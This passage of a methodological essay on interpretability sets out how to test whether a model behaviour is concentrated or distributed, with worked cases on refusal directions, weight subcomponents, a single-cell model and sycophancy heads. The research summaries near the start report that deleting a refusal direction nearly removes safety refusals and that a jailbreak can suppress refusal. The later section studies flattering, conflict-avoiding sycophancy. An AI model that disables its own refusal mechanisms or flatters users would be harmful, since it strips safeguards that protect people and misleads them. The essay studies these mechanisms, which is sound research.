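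The experiments roughly agree. Deleting the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but refusal rates for the non-safety categories stayed at about 0.3 to 0.5. The test set was balanced so that the unaltered model had a refusal rate of 0.5. If these figures use the same design, refusals in some non-safety categories hardly changed. Deleting a direction computed from all 11 sets together suppressed refusal much more broadly. Whether refusal has one direction therefore depends partly on the prompts used to define refusal.

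Whichever direction Joad and colleagues added, the model refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, in much the same proportions. Overlap between the directions may partly explain this, since adding a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to another also adds half as much of the other.

*Minionese* (2026) summarises two other revisions. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found that whole families of directions could control refusal. Also in 2025, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing, and found that a model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak suppressed its refusal. A search for "the refusal direction" can easily combine recognising harm with refusing.

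### Features from a sparse autoencoder

To find a direction by subtracting averages, a researcher has to know which two sets of prompts to compare. A sparse autoencoder does not need this. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

On any one token, nearly all the z values are zero. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and a researcher ablates it by setting its z to zero.

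Joad and colleagues used such features to examine why different refusal directions had similar effects. For each set of prompts, they chose the ten features that were active most often on harmful prompts the model refused, relative to harmless prompts it answered. Many of these features recurred across categories, while others were specific to a particular subject or style of refusal. Steering worked best with about ten features and was unstable with fewer, so refusal depends on more than one of these features.

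The autoencoder never reproduces x exactly, and its errors can change the model's behaviour before the researcher ablates anything. The baseline should therefore be a run that uses the full reconstruction. A behaviour may also depend on what the autoencoder leaves out, and then ablating any feature will have little effect.

Larger dictionaries also tend to split a broad feature into narrower ones. Suppose a feature with an effect of 4 nats splits into forty, each active on a different fortieth of the prompts. Each one then has an average effect of 0.1 nats, as in case B, but on any single prompt one feature accounts for the full effect. Measuring the effects on each prompt would reveal this.

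### Pieces of the weights

Another approach divides the model's weights instead of its activity. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, Goodfire, 2026) splits each weight matrix into a sum of subcomponents plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to one direction, and in an attention layer it can span several heads.

The method trains the subcomponents so that the model needs as few as possible on each token, and so that its output stays the same when the researcher removes any combination of the others, fully or partly. The combinations removed during training include random ones and ones that an optimiser selects to do the most damage. Testing only the removal of all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together would be too weak, because two of them might cancel each other out, so that removing both is harmless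 but removing either one alone is not.

Braun and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used about 10,000, with an average of 205 needed per token. When they varied the number available from half to four times that amount, the number in use stayed roughly constant, so the subcomponents did not appear to split as features do.

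Most heads in the model's second layer attend to the previous token to some degree, and one head does so most strongly. Braun and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both of which span several heads. Of the query subcomponents they tested, this was the only one whose ablation greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Attention to the previous token is therefore spread over heads but concentrated in a pair of subcomponents. The information the heads collect is more varied, because they read from mostly different parts of the residual stream.

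A second example shows that a small circuit can produce the right word and still be incomplete. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six subcomponents raised this to 0.895. But when an optimiser chose how strongly to switch the other subcomponents back on, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six cannot suppress the other words that the rest of the model might promote. A search for a circuit that could withstand such tests kept 150 subcomponents.

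Even the larger set was incomplete, since the same kind of test lowered its probability to 0.443. The decomposition as a whole is also incomplete. Running the model with only the subcomponents rated as having any importance raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. For a model this small, that is promising but far from a full account, and a search of these subcomponents could still find nothing because of what the decomposition missed.

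### A unit for anything

A flexible enough search might find a single unit for any behaviour, and a search over directions always can at the end of the network. Subtracting the wrong answer's unembedding vector from the right answer's gives a direction, and deleting that direction just before the output always brings the logit difference to zero, however many components produced the difference. A direction is more informative if it works for many answers or from an earlier layer.

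Fitting a direction adds another problem, because a direction in a residual stream of width 4,096 has 4,096 adjustable numbers. For any split of 100 prompts into halves, even a random one, there will nearly always be a direction that separates the two halves perfectly.

A direction can also work by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. Suppose they work as follows:

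- Unit 1 copies the input, but nothing later reads it.
- Unit 2 is always zero, but the output would count it twice.
- Unit 3 copies the input, and the output counts it once.

With an input of 4, the units are (4, 0, 4) and the output is 2 × 0 + 4 = 4 nats. Deleting the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 changes the units to (2, −2, 4) and the output to 2 × (−2) + 4 = 0. The direction seems to account for all 4 nats, although unit 3 produced the entire output. The output fell because the deletion moved unit 2 from 0 to −2, which cancelled unit 3's contribution.

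New prompts would not expose this mistake, because the deletion gives zero for every input. The paper recommends removing the part of the direction that later components cannot read, then repeating the intervention with the rest. In this example only unit 2 is left, and it is already zero, so deleting it changes nothing. If the model had been using the direction, most of the effect would have remained. The researcher should also check how much the readable part varies on ordinary prompts, since the model probably doesn't use a pathway that hardly varies.

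### Making the search harder to satisfy

Held-out prompts should include new subjects and new wording, because a direction fitted to one template may detect only that template. The researcher should choose the layer and token position before looking at these prompts, since trying every layer on them and keeping the best is also a form of fitting.

Random directions are a common but weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, deleting a random direction removes on average 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length, so deleting almost any fitted direction will have a larger effect. A stricter control is to shuffle the labels on the prompts and fit a new direction by the same procedure. Another is to delete directions that are as active as the original fitted direction on ordinary text but unrelated to the behaviour.

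The control should also match the claim about what a unit does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads that Qwen2.5-7B uses for sums with clock times. Removing five of them lowered performance by 1.875 nats on these sums and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's normal activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the score of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, but activity from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The heads therefore seem to carry general context rather than the instruction to add, and a random control might never have shown this.

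**Limits on fitting** make accidental success less likely. Subtracting one average from another leaves much less freedom than optimising every number in a direction for the largest effect. Joad and colleagues averaged over 32 prompts of each kind and chose the layer and position on a separate set. For parameters, Braun and colleagues' removal tests serve the same purpose, because a small set of pieces has to work under many different conditions.

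### Overturning a null result or redescribing it

If no head has an effect above 0.5 nats, a later search can change the conclusion that no small part of the network is responsible, but not the measurement itself.

A second search overturns the conclusion that the computation is distributed if it finds a source that the first search did not test. Suppose one MLP neuron detects a harmful request, and forty later heads each carry part of its signal to the end of the prompt. Removing any one head lowers performance by 0.1 nats. Removing the neuron lowers it by the full 4 nats and makes the forty heads stop writing the signal. The heads only transport what one neuron computes, so it would be wrong to call the computation distributed.

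A direction may instead only add up the outputs of forty heads. Deleting it removes the behaviour, but the intact model still uses all forty heads to produce that behaviour. Finding the direction therefore redescribes the earlier result about heads, and both results belong in the report.

A researcher can tell these situations apart by following the strength of the direction from layer to layer. In case B, x · d rises by 0.1 with each head. Deleting the direction once, after twenty heads have written to it, has an effect of only 2 nats, because the other twenty heads write to it later. If one early component wrote the whole signal, x · d would jump at that component, and a single deletion just after it would have an effect of about 4 nats. Deleting the direction at every layer, as Joad and colleagues did, cannot distinguish the two situations.

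The pair of subcomponents behind previous-token attention is an intermediate case. One shared piece of the weights controls several heads, so the heads did not each learn this attention independently. But the heads collect different information, so a behaviour that depends on that information could still be spread across them.

A redescription is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring the behaviour in case B, which only requires tracking one number, x · d, instead of forty heads. But an explanation of how the model computes that number still has to account for all forty heads.

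## Deciding whether the evidence supports distributed computation

If a researcher checks the ablation, the coverage, the threshold and the choice of unit and still finds no dominant component, they have ruled out several ways of missing one, but they haven't yet shown that many components share the computation. To show that, they need measurements that would have come out differently if the computation were concentrated.

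### The concentration curve

A concentration curve shows how quickly a behaviour disappears as the researcher removes more components together. A threshold sweep counts the components above each cutoff, while this curve measures what their joint removal does. The researcher ranks the components by effect on one set of prompts, then removes the top k together on a second set:

share lost at k = (M intact − M with the top k removed) / (M intact − M with the behaviour gone)

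M is the same measure as before, and the denominator is the total effect, which is 4 nats in all three invented models. In a real model, a closely matched prompt that does not call for the behaviour can give the value of M when the behaviour is absent. Removing random sets of k components from the same layers gives a second curve for comparison.

| Heads removed together | Case A | Case B | Case C, ranked by removal | Case C, ranked by restoration |
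|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% | almost 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 50% | almost 0% | 100% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 100% |
| 576 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 100% |

In case C, a ranking by removal is arbitrary, so the two responsible heads are in the same group only by chance. The percentages in that column are averages over many such rankings. A ranking by restoration puts the pair at the top, so the curve jumps at two heads.

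The table's figures for cases A and B are based on perfect rankings. With 100 prompts and a standard error of 0.05 nats, only about 19 of the top forty heads in case B would be real carriers. If the errors add up in the same way as the effects, removing those forty heads would appear to reduce the behaviour by 5.3 nats on the same 100 prompts, which is more than the whole behaviour. On new prompts, the reduction would be 1.9 nats. Ranking on 400 prompts would put about 36 carriers in the top forty, and removing those forty heads would reduce the behaviour by 3.6 nats.

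*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses nearly this design. It ranks a model's attention heads by their sensitivity to the content of a reasoning problem, and separately by their sensitivity to its abstract structure. It then zeroes the top k heads from each ranking, for every k from zero to half of all heads, and measures the logit difference. At each k it also zeroes five random selections of k heads from outside both groups. This control runs short of heads at the largest values of k. When k is half of all heads, fewer than k remain outside the two groups unless the groups are identical.

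Large groups cause other problems too. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, the induction-related group in Pythia 2.8B contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. The group takes up more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so those layers have too few other heads to form a random control set of the same size. Ablating the group removed 108.5% of the induction effect, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so at that point the curve mostly measures general damage to the model.

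The first steps in k also need to be small. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) removed different percentages of the heads that help a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. It concluded that heads contribute additively, with varying strength, and that a few exceptional heads don't dominate. In Llama 3 8B, 1% of the heads is about ten, and a curve that starts at ten heads can't rule out one exceptional head among them.

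Some papers don't measure the curve. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ablated heads one at a time, found no significant change on most samples, and concluded that many heads carry information from the image to the text. The result would be the same if only two redundant heads carried the information. The paper's main method is better suited to the question because it removes 75% of the heads at a time. Removing more than half at once identified a smaller set of heads that accounted for the behaviour as well as the set found with smaller removals. With the smaller removals, interactions between heads had probably hidden some of the important ones.

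### The effective number of components

The curve requires many joint ablations. A simpler summary uses only the single-component effects that the search has already measured:

effective number = (sum of effects)² / (sum of squared effects)

In case A this is 4² / 4² = 1. In case B it is 4² / (40 × 0.1²) = 16 / 0.4 = 40. In case C every effect is zero, so the number is 0 / 0, which is undefined.

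When heads form a chain, the effective number adds information that the concentration curve lacks. Suppose ten heads each pass a signal to the next, so that removing any one eliminates the behaviour's full 4 nats. The concentration curve reaches 100% at one head, as in case A, but the effective number is 40² / (10 × 4²) = 10. The single effects sum to 40 nats, ten times the behaviour's total, which again suggests a chain.

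Large effects dominate the effective number. If one head contributes 2 nats and 200 others contribute 0.01 each, the effective number is about 4, although half of the behaviour is spread over 200 heads. Opposing heads distort it even more. One head with an effect of 6 nats and another with an effect of −2 give 4² / (36 + 4) = 0.4, which makes no sense as a count. It is therefore better to calculate the number separately for supporting and opposing heads.

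Noise also biases it. Squaring turns random errors of either sign into positive numbers, so each head adds the square of its standard error to the sum of squares, on average. For case B with 100 prompts:

- The noise adds 1,152 × 0.05² = 2.88.
- The sum of squared effects rises from 0.40 to 3.28.
- The squared sum rises from 16 to 18.88, if the heads' errors are independent.
- The effective number becomes 18.88 / 3.28, or about 6.

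Forty equal contributors therefore look like six. Subtracting 2.88 from both the numerator and the denominator corrects the estimate to 40, but only on average. The sum of 1,152 noisy effects has a standard error of about 1.7 nats, so the corrected estimate would be 6 if the sum were one standard error too low and 74 if it were one standard error too high. With 2,500 prompts, the range would be 33 to 47.

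In case C, the measured effects are pure noise, so the effective number (the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares) averages about 1. A pair of redundant heads would therefore look like the single head in case A. The effective number is meaningful only if the sum of the effects is clearly above zero. To find that sum's standard error, the researcher should add up the heads' effects on each prompt and measure how much the totals vary across prompts, which also accounts for correlated errors.

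A claim of additive distribution also requires the separate effects to add up to the whole. The supplement to *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, the Geneformer study, has a useful test for this:

unexplained effect = |total effect − sum of single effects| − 1.96 × standard error of the difference

A positive result means that the effects do not add. The result was positive in 10 of 16 comparisons from scGPT, another model of single cells, and the median was 72.5% of the total effect. Unless the standard error is small, a negative result is weak evidence that the effects do add. In case B with 100 prompts, the margin would be about 3.3 nats, so any sum between 0.7 and 7.3 nats would pass.

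### Damage that is specific to the behaviour

A group of components can pass all these tests and still have no special role in the behaviour, because every task may depend on the same components. Comparing the group with random sets does little to rule this out, since a typical random set contains few of the components that every task depends on.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used other tasks as the control. They studied five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated which 10% of components mattered most. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected on at least half of its prompts. They then ablated each circuit, measured accuracy on 200 new prompts, and calculated a specificity gap:

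specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits

| Unit | Gap with EAP-IG (points) | Gap with RelP (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

RelP, like EAP-IG, estimates effects from gradients. For most tasks, removing the task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. A researcher who studied only one of these tasks could have concluded that the task's computation was distributed over those blocks, when they probably do general work for the whole model.

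Part of the small gap may come from accuracy reaching its floor. Removing several whole MLP blocks can leave a model unable to do any task, and then it hardly matters which task's circuit the blocks came from. The circuits also depended heavily on the estimation method. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of only 0.23.

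As with split autoencoder features, averaging over prompts can exaggerate how spread out a behaviour is when the selected neurons vary from prompt to prompt. With EAP-IG, neurons selected on at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of the circuit on a typical prompt, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks. The concentration curve and the effective number should therefore also be calculated within groups of similar prompts.

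### What different patterns of evidence suggest

| Pattern | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Many small effects that add up to the whole | Additively distributed | Look for one earlier source that drives them all |
| No single effect, but a large joint effect from a few components | Redundant, or one main component with backups | Put each component back alone and compare direct effects |
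| Single effects that add up to much more than the whole | A chain, or components that all have to be present | Remove them in pairs |
| Nothing until a whole layer goes | Many components within the layer, or general damage | Remove random halves of the layer and test unrelated text |
| Nothing, whatever the researcher removes | No evidence about distribution | Find an intervention that does move the measure |

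Real results can fit more than one row. The result of ablating four heads together in the small retrieval model resembles the second row, but additive contributions could produce the same result when the effect is measured by accuracy.

Even a widely distributed computation must fail when enough of the network is removed. If a measure survives every intervention, as in the last pattern, the interventions probably do not reach whatever the measure depends on. This pattern is easy to mistake for strong evidence of distributed computation because each additional null result seems to support that conclusion.

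### Geneformer and a score that may not have been able to move

The Geneformer study bases its claim of distributed redundancy on null results from three kinds of intervention. The model has 18 layers with 18 attention heads each and was trained on about 30 million cells. The test data came from experiments that suppressed one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed expression. For each of 280 suppressed genes, the study used the model's attention between that gene and every other gene to predict which ones would change. The average AUROC was 0.704, where 0.5 is chance.

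The study ranked all 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory relationships between genes. It then zeroed heads, made them attend equally to every gene, or zeroed MLP blocks.

| Intervention | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Zero the top 5, 10 or 20 ranked heads | at most 0.0003 either way |
| Zero the top 50 ranked heads | −0.0021, not significant |
| Zero 20 random heads | −0.0071 |
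| Zero 50 random heads | −0.0002, not significant |
| Zero all 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.0000 |
| Flatten attention in the top 5 or 10 ranked heads | at most 0.0004 either way |
| Zero the MLP block in layer 15, or those in layers 13 to 15 | 0.0000 |
| Zero the MLP block in layer 8 | −0.0053 |

The baseline of 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13, the study's preselected main layer. If the ablation scores also come from layer 13, some of these interventions happen too late to affect them. Each layer computes its attention before its MLP block runs, so zeroing the MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15, or the heads in layer 14, cannot change attention in layer 13. These conditions all show a change of exactly 0.0000. The study reports no p-value for them, as expected if all 280 scores were identical to the baseline.

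The same explanation could account for the study's most surprising claim, that "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. Attention matches the database best in the late layers, with a peak at layer 15, so many top-ranked heads may come after layer 13. Random heads come from all layers, including early ones that can affect the score. The results also don't consistently support the claim, because zeroing 50 random heads did less damage than zeroing 20 random heads, and less than zeroing the top 50 ranked heads.

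As a control for ineffective interventions, the study compared the model's internal vectors and outputs before and after six of the interventions, across 2,000 cells. All six changed the vectors, with maximum cosine distances from 0.023 to 0.190, and flattening top-ranked heads changed the outputs 23 times as much as flattening the same number of random heads. The study concludes that the null results reflect real redundancy.

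This control shows that the interventions changed the model, but not that they could change the score. The largest distance, 0.190, came from zeroing the MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15, which left the score unchanged. The smallest distance came from zeroing the MLP block in layer 8, which lowered the score more than any of the other five interventions did. A score that depends only on earlier layers explains this pattern well, unlike redundancy.

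The score may also reflect very little computation. A gene's variance across cells predicted the changed genes with an AUROC of 0.881, far better than attention did. Adding attention to a predictor based on such simple features lowered its AUROC by 0.0004. If attention mostly reflects properties already present in the input, the model may have no regulatory computation to distribute.

The control shows that the interventions ran, and a shortage of data is unlikely, since the study could detect drops of about 0.003. The control does not rule out that the score was insensitive to the ablations, that the ranking picked the wrong heads, or that the information comes straight from the input. The study did not remove the 324 heads one at a time. The largest drop, 0.0071, was only 3.5% of the gap between the score and chance, so the study never found a total effect to divide among components. The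 paper acknowledges that it has no decisive positive control.

A researcher could settle the question by repeating the experiment on layers 0 to 12 only, first removing each head separately and then removing larger and larger groups. If the score falls sharply, a concentration curve would show how many heads must be removed to cause the drop. If the score stays near 0.70 after removing all the heads in these layers, those heads are not producing it.

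A later study of the same model, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), tested joint effects directly by ablating sparse autoencoder features together. The joint effects were smaller than the sum of the separate effects, with a ratio of 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for eight groups of three. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but redundant components would give ratios above 1, as in case C. Ratios below 1 suggest that the features form a chain, or that the measure could not fall much further.

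### Sycophancy and a cutoff that measures something else

Jain and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B on 948 social situations, each with four different system prompts. Three prompts described a person who agrees too readily, out of warmth, to flatter or to avoid conflict, and the fourth described a neutral person. The researchers zeroed each of 96 attention heads in six layers and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token predictions changed. The model has 42 layers of 16 heads, so the search covered 14% of its heads.

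A head counted as selective for one kind of sycophancy if ablating it affected that kind at least 1.5 times as much as it affected the other two on average. Twenty-six heads met this threshold for warmth, and none met it for flattery or conflict avoidance. Jain and colleagues conclude that flattery and conflict avoidance rely on more distributed mechanisms and a shared set of general heads.

The cutoff tests whether a head matters more for one kind of sycophancy than for the others, so finding zero heads that pass it is not evidence of distribution. A single head that produced all three kinds equally would have a ratio of 1 and fail the cutoff every time. The evidence for a shared set of heads is compatible with a very concentrated mechanism.

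The joint ablations seem more relevant. For warmth, removing ten heads together had 4.4% as much effect as zeroing a full layer. The figure was 1.6% for flattery and 1.7% for conflict avoidance. Jain and colleagues take these low percentages as confirmation that the encoding is distributed. But zeroing a full layer also damages grammar, word choice and everything else that depends on that layer. A group of heads could produce all of the sycophancy and still have only a few percent of the effect of zeroing the layer.

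The three percentages also differ mostly because the effect of zeroing the full layer differs. The ten heads moved predictions by fairly similar amounts (0.070, 0.052 and 0.061 nats), but dividing these amounts by the percentages implies that zeroing the full layer moved predictions by about 1.6, 3.2 and 3.6 nats.

This also weakens the earlier evidence for redundancy, the finding that removing sycophancy directions changed the behaviour by less than 7%. That percentage is also measured relative to full-layer damage. The researchers removed the directions in only one layer at a time and only at the last token, so later layers could reread the description of the person, which was still in the prompt.

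Smaller groups of heads gave an odd result. For warmth, the separate effects of six heads added up to 0.032 nats, but removing all six moved predictions by only 0.006 nats. Some of the heads probably push predictions in opposite directions, so their effects partly cancel when all six are removed. Jain and colleagues write that the six compensate for one another, but that cannot be right, because a removed head can't compensate for anything.

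Sums of separate effects are hard to interpret when the effects are measured by KL divergence. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so two equal contributions in the same direction have a joint effect about twice the sum of their separate effects. The pair of heads described in the study as most synergistic had a joint effect of 1.74 times the sum, which simple addition of the two heads' contributions can explain.

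The study gives good evidence that none of the 96 heads has a large effect on the next token by itself, since the largest effect, in layer 22, was only 0.018 nats. But it did not test the other 576 heads or any of the MLP blocks. The group ablations have no error bars and no comparison with ten random heads. KL divergence on a single token also does not measure sycophancy, because it can rise just because the model opens its reply with a different word, and it can stay low even when the model changes whether it goes on to agree.

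The study's data suggest a better total effect. An AI judge gave the replies an average sycophancy score of 0.940 with the flattering prompt and 0.353 with the neutral one, so removing the behaviour should lower the score by about 0.59. A researcher could rank all 672 heads and 42 MLP blocks on half of the situations, using the logit difference between an agreeing and a disagreeing reply. On the other half, the researcher could remove more and more of the top-ranked components, have the judge score the full replies, and compare the results with those from removing random sets of the same size and type. If removing ten components brought the score close to 0.35 and the model still wrote normally, the mechanism would be concentrated. If the score fell gradually over hundreds of components, and by much more than it did with random sets, that would support distributed computation.

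### Wording the claim

The wording should match the strongest test that the researcher has completed. These examples describe case B.

**Not found.** This is the right claim after a search that removed components only one at a time. It should come with the minimum detectable effect or an upper limit:

"Ablating any one of the 1,152 attention heads reduced the behaviour by at most 5% on these 400 prompts. We did not ablate multiple heads at once or test MLP blocks, so we cannot say whether the behaviour is distributed."

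**Not concentrated in a few of the units tested.** This requires a concentration curve on separate prompts, with random sets for comparison:

"Removing the ten highest-ranked heads eliminated 25% of the behaviour on new prompts, and removing the top forty eliminated 90%. Removing ten random heads eliminated about 1%, and removing forty random heads eliminated about 3.5%. We do not know whether one earlier component drives the highest-ranked heads."

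**Distributed.** This also requires the separate and joint effects to agree, the damage to be specific, and a search in other units to find no common source:

"On these prompts, the behaviour is additively distributed over about forty attention heads. Their separate effects add up to 3.9 nats, and removing all forty together has an effect of 4.0 nats. Removing a random half of them has an effect of about 2.0 nats. The same ablations barely affect unrelated tasks, and we found no earlier neuron or direction that drives the forty heads."

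For a redundant behaviour such as case C, the strongest claim would instead be: "Either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing one does not change it, removing both eliminates it, and putting either one back restores it completely."
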